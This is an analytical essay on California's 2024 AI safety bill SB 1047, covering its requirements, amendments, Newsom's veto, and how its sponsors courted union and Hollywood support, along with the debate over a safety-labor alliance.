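# How SB 1047's sponsors and AI safety advocates courted labor support

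## SB 1047, its sponsors and what unions wanted from AI law

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Its author was State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, and three advocacy groups sponsored it. (In California, the author is the legislator who carries a bill, and a sponsor is an outside group that proposes it or campaigns for it.) Both houses of the Legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. By then, several unions and many people in Hollywood had come out in its favor. This was not an obvious alliance, because California's unions had their own plans for AI law that year, which focused on jobs, contracts and employers rather than catastrophes.

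### What the bill required

The bill applied to frontier models, those among the most capable, which it identified mainly by the computing power used to train them. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that further trained a covered model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation counts but not the dollar amounts, which would change only with inflation. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), put the threshold at roughly ten times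 the computing power used for any existing model.

Developers had to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other threats to public safety counted if they were comparably grave. The definition did not mention job losses, and it excluded harm from a model merely giving out information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

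Before training a model, a developer would have to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm. The developer would have to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Before release, it would have to assess the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state Attorney General. Developers would not need a license or the state's permission to train a model. Wiener repeated this because opponents often suggested otherwise.

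The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could also seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. The bill also protected whistleblowers. Developers could not stop employees from reporting violations or unreasonable risks to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so.

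SB 1047 also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and startups the kind of computing power that only large companies could afford. The final text would only have created a consortium to design the cluster and report by January 1, 2026, provided that a later state budget funded that work.

### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and the California Legislature's record lists ten rounds of amendments. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, describes an early version with no $100 million floor. That version also covered models that used less computing power but could be expected to perform about as well. Before training a model, developers had to determine whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities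 and, if so, certify this under penalty of perjury to a new Frontier Model Division. By August, the division and the perjury clause were gone. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care" and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations and guidance.

Business groups remained opposed after these changes. At a June 18 hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce acknowledged the latest amendments were the most substantial so far. She still objected to "arbitrary thresholds", to the shutdown requirement, and above all to holding developers liable for what other people did with their models.

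The bill still passed both houses by wide margins. The Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21, the Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the amendments 30–9 the next day. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* reproduces these figures from the Legislature's log of actions. The writer Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, gave different tallies for the two August votes, 49–15 and 29–9, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

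Newsom explained the veto in a message that the California State Senate printed in *Governor's Vetoes* (2024). His main objection was that the bill classified models by size and cost rather than risk. Smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, and a law aimed only at the biggest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of where it was used or whether it handled sensitive data or critical decisions. He wanted any such law to be based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He agreed with Wiener, however, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he allowed that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

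Wiener complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had raised none of these objections while there was still time to amend it. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, doubted that anyone sincerely opposed the bill for sparing small models. One of his sources suggested, more charitably, that Newsom wanted the law to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying models. That interpretation fits the passage about high-risk settings fairly well, and unions had been asking for the same kind of AI law.

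Overriding the veto would have required two thirds of each house. The bill had received 30 votes in the Senate, more than the 27 needed for an override, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were short of the required 54, and the veto stood.

### Wiener and the three sponsors

Wiener seems to have come to the subject through San Francisco's AI scene more than through any existing constituency. Astral Codex Ten quotes a New York Times account that traces the idea for the bill to "A.I. salons" he attended in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists argued about the technology's future. At the June hearing he said the bill had two purposes, first to support competition and innovation and second to reduce extreme risks. He argued for acting early because legislators had waited for the harm to arrive with data privacy and social media, and he thought both had gone badly.

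The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the CAIS Action Fund) was the sponsor closest to the core of the bill. It is the advocacy arm of a nonprofit that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks founded. In 2023 the nonprofit published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and the signers included the heads of several leading AI companies. The same concern drove the Action Fund's interest in SB 1047. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, called the decision a gamble with public safety and warned that catastrophic threats from AI might "materialize quickly".

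Encode Justice, later renamed Encode, was a youth movement that Sneha Revanur started in 2020 as a teenager in San Jose. She was 19 when she testified for the bill. Her argument was partly about catastrophe but at least as much about who gets a say. She told the committee that a handful of companies were shaping her generation's future without its knowledge or consent, and that they could not be trusted to regulate themselves. She said the large developers had already made similar safety promises voluntarily, and asked legislators to turn those promises into law.

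The third group, Economic Security California Action, is the state affiliate of a progressive organization that campaigns to spread economic power more widely. It was not founded to address AI catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten credits the national organization with the idea of CalCompute, and the state group's statements are consistent with that. When the Senate passed the bill in May, Economic Security California Action (2024) put CalCompute in the subheading of its press release, and its director, Teri Olle, praised the cluster for opening AI to researchers, academics and startups that did not have "hundreds of millions to invest".

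How these aims ended up in one bill is less well documented. Alexander, who drew on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, wrote only that someone had "apparently" made a deal to combine the two wish lists. The bill's text suggests such a deal, because the safety duties and the CalCompute cluster occupy separate parts of the state's codes and neither depends on the other. A shared suspicion of the largest technology companies tied them together politically. The safety duties would have put those companies under supervision, and CalCompute would have let people do advanced AI research without them.

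By June the sponsors were also making each other's arguments. Revanur praised the computing cluster as a way to "democratize" innovation. Ari Kagan, who testified for Economic Security California Action, hardly spoke about economics. He described a bill about "an extremely narrow category of risks", such as an attack that took down California's electric grid or an AI-assisted pandemic. Neither witness mentioned jobs or employers' use of AI, nor did any of the three sponsors in their statements on the day of the veto. The testimony and statements show what the sponsors thought the bill was for, but they are weak evidence of what the sponsors cared about, since advocates tend to stick to the bill under discussion.

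### What unions were asking for

For most California unions, the urgent questions about AI were who would lose work to it and on what terms. Hollywood unions faced these questions first. SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other performers, went on strike against the film and television studios from July to November 2023, and AI was one of the central issues. The contract that ended the strike generally required studios to get a performer's consent before making or using a digital replica (an AI-made copy of the performer's voice or likeness) and to pay for it. The terms covered both replicas made with the performer's help, for instance by scanning an actor on set, and replicas built from existing material.

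Truck drivers were fighting over automation in the same months, with less success. In 2023 the Legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a human operator in self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds, but Newsom vetoed it. The Teamsters union (2023), which had made the bill a priority, called this his worst veto for good-paying transportation careers and noted that more than 90 percent of the Legislature had voted for the bill.

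The union movement came back in 2024 with a longer list. The California Federation of Labor Unions, also called the California Labor Federation, is the state branch of the AFL-CIO and speaks for unions with about 2.3 million members. In April the California Labor Federation announced 17 bills that it was sponsoring, in *Labor's 2024 Legislative Priorities Reflect the Urgency to Shape the Future* (2024). Five of them concerned AI or automation:

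| Bill | What it would have done, as of April 2024 |
|---|---|
| AB 2602 | Limit contracts that let a digital replica stand in for a performer |
| AB 2286 | Require a human safety operator in driverless trucks over 10,000 pounds |
| SB 915 | Let local governments decide whether driverless commercial vehicles may operate |
| SB 1220 | Stop public agencies from contracting with call centers that use AI in place of California workers |
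| SB 1446 | Set staffing rules for self-checkout and limit job losses from new checkout technology |

"We should never let robots replace us," said Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's leader. SB 1047 was not on the list, nor was it on the federation's agenda for the final floor votes in August (California Labor Federation, 2024). That agenda named the unions behind four of the five AI bills: SAG-AFTRA for replicas, the Teamsters and the transport union SMART for trucks, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) for call centers, and the United Food and Commercial Workers for retail. These omissions are limited evidence of labor's position on SB 1047, because both documents dealt mainly with bills the federation sponsored, and a union can support a bill without sponsoring it. But the documents are good evidence of where labor was putting its own effort.

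The two kinds of law also differed in whom they covered. A workplace AI law binds any organization that uses the technology on workers, such as a studio, a supermarket or a county office, whatever the size of the model, while SB 1047 would have bound only the handful of companies able to spend $100 million on training. SB 1047 would not have covered a county that replaced its call center staff with a modest chatbot.

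That example resembled a real bill, SB 1220, which the federation and SEIU California sponsored, according to *SB 1220*, an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The version that reached Newsom in September would have barred state and local agencies from using call centers for public benefits where AI would eliminate or automate the core of a worker's job. Newsom vetoed it on September 22, a week before he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1220 Veto Message* (2024) that technology "can and should enhance the experience of the workforce". So if Newsom did prefer regulating uses of AI to regulating models, that preference did not extend to this use. His SB 1047 message nevertheless listed "disruptions in the workforce" among the current risks that the Legislature's other AI bills had addressed that year.

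Performers fared better. On September 17, Newsom signed two bills on digital replicas at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles. AB 2602, as SAG-AFTRA summarized it, bars contract terms that let a replica of a living performer's voice or likeness replace work the performer would otherwise do, unless the contract describes the intended uses in reasonably specific terms and a lawyer or union represented the performer. AB 1836 requires the estate's consent before anyone uses a deceased person's voice or likeness in a replica, and it removes earlier exemptions for film and television.

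Fran Drescher, the union's president, presented the new replica laws as an extension of what the strike had won. At the signing, when SB 1047 had been on the governor's desk for eight days, she also said that AI threatened "workers in all fields, in all industries everywhere", and that no technology should enter society without "extreme caution" about its long-term impact on humanity.

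## How unions and Hollywood figures came to endorse SB 1047

By the time Drescher gave that speech, SAG-AFTRA had publicly backed SB 1047 for about a week, and two other unions had backed it earlier. On the day of the veto, the sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) claimed the support of five unions in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024): SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions.

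The five unions had done very different things for the bill. A union can send a lobbyist to a hearing, write to the governor, or register its support with a legislative committee, which may take little more than a letter. Its officers can also sign an open letter in their own names without committing the union. The sponsors' statement is the only known evidence that UFCW and the state federation supported the bill.

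| Union | Earliest dated evidence | Form of support |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers | April 2, 2024 | Registered support |
| SEIU California | June 18 | Registered support; its lobbyist spoke for the bill on July 2 |
| SAG-AFTRA | September 10 | Appeal to its members and a letter to Newsom; its leaders also signed the artists' letter |
| UFCW | September 29 | The sponsors named it as a supporter |
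| California Federation of Labor Unions | September 29 | The sponsors named it as a supporter |

### Registered support in the Legislature

The first union to back the bill was the District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity, which represents construction workers. It was the only union among the 41 supporters, including the sponsors, that Senate Judiciary Committee staff listed for the April 2 hearing. Most of the others were AI startups, investors and AI safety organizations, along with student groups at Harvard and MIT. The staff's summary said the bill had the support of "a host of tech companies and labor organizations", which overstated the labor support. For the arguments for and against the bill, the staff quoted Wiener, the sponsors and the opponents, but not the Iron Workers, whose reasons are unknown.

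Three weeks later, no union spoke for the bill when it came before another Senate committee. CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), shows only three supporters coming forward after the main witnesses: a lobbyist for the CAIS Action Fund, a startup founder who was advising on the bill, and a representative of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology.

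By June the bill had moved to the Assembly, where the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 39 supporters. SEIU California was new to the list and the only union on it, because the Iron Workers, who had been on the Senate list, had dropped off. The Iron Workers had probably not changed their minds, since the sponsors still counted them as supporters in September, along with the startup Imbue, which had also dropped off. Most likely, some groups that wrote to the Senate did not write again to the Assembly.

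SEIU was a much more valuable ally for the sponsors because it has nearly two million members nationally, but its reasons for supporting the bill are no better documented. The committee's staff quoted supportive statements from two of the sponsors and a coalition of labs and startups, but none from SEIU.

SEIU sent its lobbyist, Terry Brennand, to the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), he gave his name, organization and the words "in support". The chair had told everyone but the main witnesses to say no more than that, so his brevity doesn't show indifference. But another bill that morning suggests what unions could get when they pushed. Brennand withdrew SEIU's opposition to a bill on the inspector general of BART, the Bay Area's rail system, after the committee agreed to amendments protecting employees' right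 to have a union representative present at interviews. He mentioned no amendments when he spoke on SB 1047.

Lobbyists for the California Labor Federation and UFCW spoke at the same hearing for SB 1340, a bill on enforcing job discrimination law locally, but neither spoke for SB 1047. This is weak evidence on its own, because lobbyists come and go as their bills come up, but it is consistent with the federation leaving SB 1047 off its August agenda.

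The bill's backers were not presenting it as a labor cause that month either. After the Assembly vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office published his thanks to leaders "from across industry, academia, and civil society". In another release from Wiener's office, on a floor vote, Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund credited "months of constructive engagement across industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders". Wiener may have meant "civil society" to include unions, but neither man singled them out. As far as the documents show, the bill passed both houses with two unions on record and very little visible campaigning by either. The public push from labor and Hollywood came in September, when only Newsom was left to persuade.

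### SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom

On September 10, SAG-AFTRA posted on X asking its members to support the bill. The next day, The Verge made public the union's letter to the governor in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill*. The Verge had also obtained letters from the National Organization for Women (NOW), a feminist group with about 500,000 members, and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California.

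SAG-AFTRA wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses," citing harms its members had already suffered from deepfake pornography made without their consent and the theft of their likenesses. It also pointed to the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. It concluded that policymakers had a responsibility to "protect our members and the public" and called SB 1047 "a measured first step".

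The argument is weakest where it moves from deepfakes and stolen likenesses to the risk that a future model could help someone build a weapon. SB 1047 would have done nothing about the former, and performers' experience with them is not evidence of the weapon risk. That experience does support a more general claim, that AI companies and their customers will not protect other people unless the law makes them. As an argument for that claim, the letter is reasonable enough, and the phrase "first step" suggests that the union saw the bill as the start of something larger.

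The Verge thought the three groups saw "strategic value" in joining the coalition, since the bill was not designed to address their main concerns. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, came close to confirming this for her organization when she told The Verge she saw the bill as part of a broader project to hold Big Tech accountable. The union did not describe its motives in those terms.

The endorsement was unusual for SAG-AFTRA. Its 2024 legislation tracker listed 18 other state and federal AI bills, mostly on topics like replicas, deepfakes and copyright. The Verge's later report, *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*, said SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed that did not directly concern its own industry. The sponsors evidently valued the endorsement, since their campaign site linked to coverage of it under a headline that called SAG-AFTRA "one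 of California's most influential unions".

In another letter to Newsom, dated September 19, a group of organizations asked him to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill that would require AI developers to publish information about their training data. NAVA (2024), an association of voice actors, posted the letter on its website. AB 2013 was closer to performers' usual concerns than SB 1047, since voice actors' recordings may be part of the training data.

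### The artists' letter

Newsom was publicly undecided that week but did not sound encouraging. At a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers and asked which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical. "I can't solve for everything," he said. He also told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was the sort of bill where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were.

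The sponsors were already recruiting people with large audiences. Two weeks before the deadline, they published the SB 1047 coalition's *Help spread the word!* page, which asked "creators and influencers" to record short videos urging Newsom to sign and offered them talking points, a draft script and feedback. By September 24, at least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had posted in support of the bill, including Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Mark Ruffalo and Alyssa Milano. It is unknown how many of them used the sponsors' material.

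On September 24, more than 125 actors, directors, producers, musicians and other entertainment figures released an open letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom…* (2024) also lists Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay and Pedro Pascal among the signers. They thanked Newsom for the replica laws he had signed a week earlier, then told him that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". They argued that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction, and that leading engineers and academics took seriously what the bill's "billionaire opponents" dismissed as fantasy. They cited a letter in which more than 110 current and former employees of top AI companies warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons and cyberattacks easier.

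The artists did not claim any expertise of their own about catastrophic risk, but they could offer fame and a political relationship with Governor Newsom. "We voted for you," they reminded him, adding that they wanted to go on believing he would stand up for everyone and "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". Ruffalo, Hamill, Rhimes and others had also backed Newsom in the 2021 recall election, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign.

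Much of SAG-AFTRA's leadership signed too, including Drescher, chief negotiator Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, secretary-treasurer Joely Fisher and 12 members of the national board. The union had already endorsed the bill in its own letter. The leaders' signatures did not commit the union, but they suggested that its endorsement was more than a favor from its legislative staff.

The signers who explained themselves gave different reasons. Jason George, a board member who had helped negotiate the end of the 2023 strike, said that performers were "the canaries in the coal mine" and had learned early how much AI would change. Sean Astin, also on the board, wrote to Newsom separately that this was the only bill that tried to regulate the largest models and the computing clusters of the giant technology companies. The comedian Adam Conover had endorsed the bill in a video without sharing the fear of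 extinction that motivated the CAIS Action Fund. He dismissed much talk of a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing" and criticized the billionaires running the industry, who he thought were creating real risks and doing too little about them.

It is less clear who gathered these names. Dean Ball, who writes about technology policy, credits Encode. A person in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signers had written the letter, which The Verge took as a sign of genuine enthusiasm. Both could be true, since a signer could have written the letter and Encode could have collected the signatures. The Center for AI Safety was also involved, at least by the end. On veto day, the sponsors told reporters who wanted to interview Fisher, Astin, George or Ruffalo to write to an address at the center.

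The same anonymous person said that some of the celebrities thought Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with fanfare. They suspected he wanted the public to believe he had dealt with AI so that he could veto SB 1047, which they called the "big one". Others still trusted him to sign it.

### The sponsors' case for a broad coalition

The sponsors argued first from public safety. If a model helped someone shut down the power grid, everyone who depended on the grid would suffer, so any organization had reason to care about the bill, whatever work its members did. In their veto-day statement, the sponsors emphasized the breadth of their support. Alongside the unions, they listed more than 70 academic researchers, over 120 employees of frontier AI companies, more than 100 youth leaders, NOW, the parents' group Parents Together and the Latino Community Foundation. They also counted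 more than 180 artists, up from about 125 five days earlier.

Supporters of the bill also argued that large technology companies should be held accountable. At the April 23 hearing, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said that a handful of companies controlled access to computing power and so decided what others could create with it. She noted that Meta was planning to buy 350,000 specialized chips, while Stanford's main AI lab had 68. In July, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that nobody had thought to ask Facebook a decade earlier whether it had tried to work out its algorithms' effects on society. He said he did not want technology companies to set the agenda again. After the veto, Wiener called it a setback for everyone who believed in "oversight of massive corporations".

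The argument for oversight was probably easier for unions to accept because it depended only on the belief that powerful companies behave better under supervision, which unions already held, and not on any view about biological weapons or runaway models. But the sponsors argued that unions should support the bill as part of the public, and did not claim it would save jobs.

Finally, the sponsors had to persuade Newsom himself. When they appealed to influencers, they said the purpose was "to show Governor Newsom that people want him to sign". They also gave supporters a script for calling the governor's office, and later counted over 4,000 calls in September. Prominent California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, were urging him to veto the bill. Unions and Hollywood liberals were among the few groups that could tell a Democratic governor with national ambitions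 that signing it would please his own side. The sponsors did not say this so bluntly in public, but the artists' letter strongly suggests that this was its purpose.

The sponsors also showcased the coalition's Hollywood members. In his veto-day tribute, Wiener praised leaders "from Hollywood to women's groups to youth activists" but did not mention unions as such. The sponsors offered reporters interviews with SAG-AFTRA's officers and board members, but not with anyone from the other four unions.

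### What is missing from the record

There appears to be no published first-hand account of how the sponsors approached the unions. Wiener, Calvin, Gandhi and Olle all spoke often about the bill, but none seems to have said who contacted SEIU or the state federation, what the unions asked for, or whether the sponsors promised anything in return.

It is also unclear when the federation and UFCW joined. The sponsors' claim is probably true, since inventing the support of California's most powerful labor body would have been risky. But the support must have been quiet. When The Verge named the bill's powerful supporters on September 24, it included SEIU and SAG-AFTRA but not the federation, which would be a strange omission if the federation had been campaigning. The federation may have joined in the last few days, or endorsed the bill earlier and done little to publicize it.

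The bill's text gives only weak evidence of a bargain with the unions. In the April and June versions, employees of AI developers could take their concerns to the Attorney General. By August they could also go to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces wage and workplace laws. Wiener had promised in June to expand the whistleblower protections, but the committee's staff said he would do so with the Assembly Judiciary Committee and did not mention a union. The change would have helped engineers at a few AI companies but few, if any, SEIU or UFCW members.

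## Did safety advocates neglect workers? The dispute over the alliance

The alliance invites two opposite complaints. One is that safety advocates used labor's influence to promote a bill that offered workers little of what unions were asking for that year, since it did almost nothing about job loss, surveillance or automated management. The other came from Dean Ball, the technology policy writer, who thought the advocates were getting too close to unions and might turn AI safety into a campaign against AI in general. The bill's defenders thought it was right to deal only with catastrophes and leave the workplace to other bills.

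### The charge of neglect

Under SB 1047, a company could have spent more than $100 million training a model, met every safety requirement, and sold the model to employers who used it to watch, schedule, fire or replace their staff. Yet the sponsors counted five unions among the bill's supporters. On this view, the unions endorsed someone else's cause while some of their own bills, such as SB 1220 on call centers, failed.

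Safety advocates had raised the subject of jobs before SB 1047. In a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the Future of Life Institute asked, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" The institute supported SB 1047 in April 2024 and suggested several improvements. Senate Judiciary Committee staff quoted its suggestions about the $500 million damage threshold, property damage from weapons, outside audits and private donations to CalCompute, but none about work.

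The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came closer to the subject in its June analysis, which quoted the AI principles of TechEquity, a group that wants technology to benefit everyone equitably. TechEquity's first principle was that people affected by AI should have "agency to shape the technology" that determines their access to employment, housing and healthcare. Another was that developers, vendors and the organizations using AI should have to prove their tools do no harm. SB 1047 included something like this requirement for catastrophic harm, but it did very little to give affected workers a say.

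There is less evidence of labor organizations making this charge in the Legislature. No union was among the registered opponents in April or June. The June analysis also listed groups that would support the bill if Wiener amended it, but the only two were the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, which work on digital rights and privacy. Unions that disliked the bill's priorities may have thought it wasn't worth opposing.

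Democrats on the House science committee made a broader version of the charge. From the New World's *Need to Know*, a newsletter issue that collected criticism of the bill, quotes them as objecting that it focused on hypothetical existential risks while "largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks". The California Chamber of Commerce similarly complained that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". But the chamber was arguing for less regulation of AI developers, not more protection for workers, so its complaint does little to support the charge that safety advocates neglected workers.

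Some writers on the left defended the bill, though the charge that safety advocates neglected workers might have appealed to the left. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) described the fight as one over whether the AI industry would accept regulation and liability, and blamed the veto on the industry's pressure campaign. That was apparently reason enough for a socialist magazine to support the bill, whether or not it addressed working conditions.

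### What the bill gave workers

The bill contained some provisions for workers, and they grew between June and August. The most important were the whistleblower protections, which Wiener agreed to expand in June after the Assembly privacy committee recommended it.

The pressure for whistleblower protections seems to have come from inside AI companies. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* (2024) connects the recommendation to two events in the preceding weeks. Current and former OpenAI and Google employees had called for stronger protections, and Vox had reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign nondisparagement agreements or risk losing stock options worth up to millions of dollars. The employees calling for protections pointed out that existing law mainly covered people who reported illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.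 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said she had helped add the protections because industry insiders felt muzzled.

The new wording came a little later. Summaries of the bill's successive versions, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), suggest that it was added in early July and that labor organizations gained a role in CalCompute in August.

| | June 18 proposal | Final text |
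|---|---|---|
| Who could report | A developer's employees | Employees of developers and their contractors, corporate officers, and outside contractors and unpaid advisors working on critical harm |
| To whom | Attorney General | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner |
| About what | Violations of the bill | Violations, or any AI model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if no one had broken a law |
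| Who would plan CalCompute | Consultants from laboratories, universities, professional associations and the private sector | A 14-member consortium, with labor organizations among five eligible groups |
| Board of Frontier Models | Five members, no seat reserved for labor | Nine members, no seat reserved for labor |

The final protections were fairly strong for people who worked on frontier models. A contractor's employee who tested a model for dangerous abilities could have gone to the state without having to show that anyone had broken the law. Developers would also have had to set up an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who used it monthly updates on the investigation. The channel would have covered violations of "any other law" as well as the bill's safety duties, so in principle an employee could have used it to report labor law violations by a developer.

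But the protections would not have helped a warehouse worker whose employer bought an AI system to track her movements, unless she had evidence that the system could cause a catastrophe. The July version would also have let the Labor Commissioner sue over violations, but the final text left that power to the Attorney General alone.

Labor had a small role in CalCompute. The final text of SB 1047 made "representatives of impacted workforce labor organizations" eligible for the consortium but did not set a number. (Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, set it at three.) The consortium would have had to recommend ways to "prioritize the use of the current public sector workforce" in running the cluster. A public-employee union would plausibly ask for this, and SEIU had supported SB 1047 since June, but there is no direct evidence of who requested it. The consortium also depended on later funding. The Board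 of Frontier Models had seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety but none for labor.

The charge that safety advocates neglected workers is right about job loss, surveillance and automated management, on which the bill had no rules, but wrong if it means that the bill gave workers nothing.

### The case for a narrow bill

The bill's defenders could cite the sponsors' public-safety argument, which applies especially strongly to some workers. Hospital staff and grocery clerks, many of whom belong to SEIU and UFCW, would be among the people most exposed in a pandemic started with an AI-designed virus. A union that cares about its members' safety could find such a bill worthwhile even without a clause about layoffs.

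Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that SB 1047's duties "will not address all of AI's risks and harms" but were a necessary step. Under the final text, those duties would have applied in addition to any imposed by other laws, and the bill would not have limited anyone's rights under existing law. It also would not have prevented the Legislature from passing strict rules on automated management.

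Legislators were considering other bills, including Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930, which the Senate committee's April analysis listed separately from SB 1047. Under AB 2930, organizations that used automated tools to make important decisions about people would have had to assess the tools' impact every year and notify the people affected. It makes sense to separate such rules from a bill about weapons and cyberattacks, because the rules would apply to many more organizations and require different expertise to enforce.

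However, this defense depends on the other bills becoming law and giving workers what SB 1047 left out. AB 331, an earlier Bauer-Kahan bill on automated decisions, had stalled in an appropriations committee, and Newsom vetoed SB 1220.

SB 1047 was also broader than its defenders implied. Besides including CalCompute, the version before the Assembly committee in June would have required frontier developers and cloud companies to publish their prices and avoid unfair discrimination between customers. Wiener said this would give startups the same opportunities as larger companies. The pricing rules had nothing to do with catastrophe and were gone from the final text, but for months the bill addressed the economic interests of startups. The obvious difference between startups and workers is that Economic Security California Action, which argued for the pricing rules, was one of the bill's sponsors,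 and no union was.

Still, helping startups carried little political risk. Even the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, praised CalCompute. A rule on automated management would have given every large employer in California a reason to fight the bill. I doubt that sponsors who already faced Google and Meta would have added those opponents lightly. A union that understood this might have preferred a separate bill.

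### Ball's "unholy alliance" and Alexander's reply

After the veto, some of the bill's supporters began to talk about a wider alliance. Rob Wiblin is a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which is associated with the effective altruism movement. He asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should join a "popular front" for an "Omnibus AI Bill", now that a narrow bill had failed. The omnibus bill would combine SB 1047 with measures on disinformation, AI ethics, current safety problems and the concerns of unions and actors.

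Wiblin framed this as a question. Ball quoted it the day after the veto in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* and took it as one sign that disappointed supporters were threatening "a kind of revenge arc". He urged them not to form an "unholy alliance with the unions and the misinformation crusaders".

Ball objected partly to the laws he thought such an alliance would produce. He expected them to regulate uses of AI, for instance by requiring businesses to write impact assessments before using it for "high stakes" decisions. He argued that policymakers tend to stretch such terms until they cover practically everything valuable. He compared the result to filing paperwork with the government every time you wanted to do something new with a computer. He wrote that businesses were still working out what AI was good for, so detailed rules for each use would be premature.

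He also worried about the safety movement itself. He saw it as broadly optimistic about technology, skeptical of heavy state intervention, and quicker than most people, himself included, to see how important AI would become. He thought it would lose these qualities by joining people who simply disliked AI. He cited the actors who had backed SB 1047, claiming that they knew little about catastrophic risk and would like anything that "hurts AI". He suggested instead splitting the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, and looking for consensus on each.

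Scott Alexander answered him in Astral Codex Ten. He said he had many cultural and ethical differences with socialists and did not want to become one, but wrote that "coalition politics doesn't require perfect agreement". His example was the Second World War, in which the United States and its allies fought alongside "some unsavory socialists" without giving up capitalism or democracy. He thought safety advocates should compare what each side offered and take the better deal.

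Alexander doubted that Ball's side was offering much. Supporters had already watered down SB 1047 a great deal, he wrote, and the large technology companies had ignored the concessions and kept saying the bill would ruin California. He thought Ball needed to show that some group of opponents would accept a slightly weaker bill. The fairness of coverage in socialist magazines had surprised him. He suggested that people on the left had previously thought safety advocates were tech company stooges, and that the fight over SB 1047 had proved otherwise. But he cautioned against making too much of this, since Garrison Lovely, who wrote a Jacobin article he quoted, was himself an effective altruist.

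I find Alexander persuasive on whether safety advocates can work with unions without adopting all their views. He is much less helpful on the charge of neglect, because he asks how good a deal "we" are getting but not what the unions would get. Wiblin's omnibus bill would at least have included the unions' concerns.
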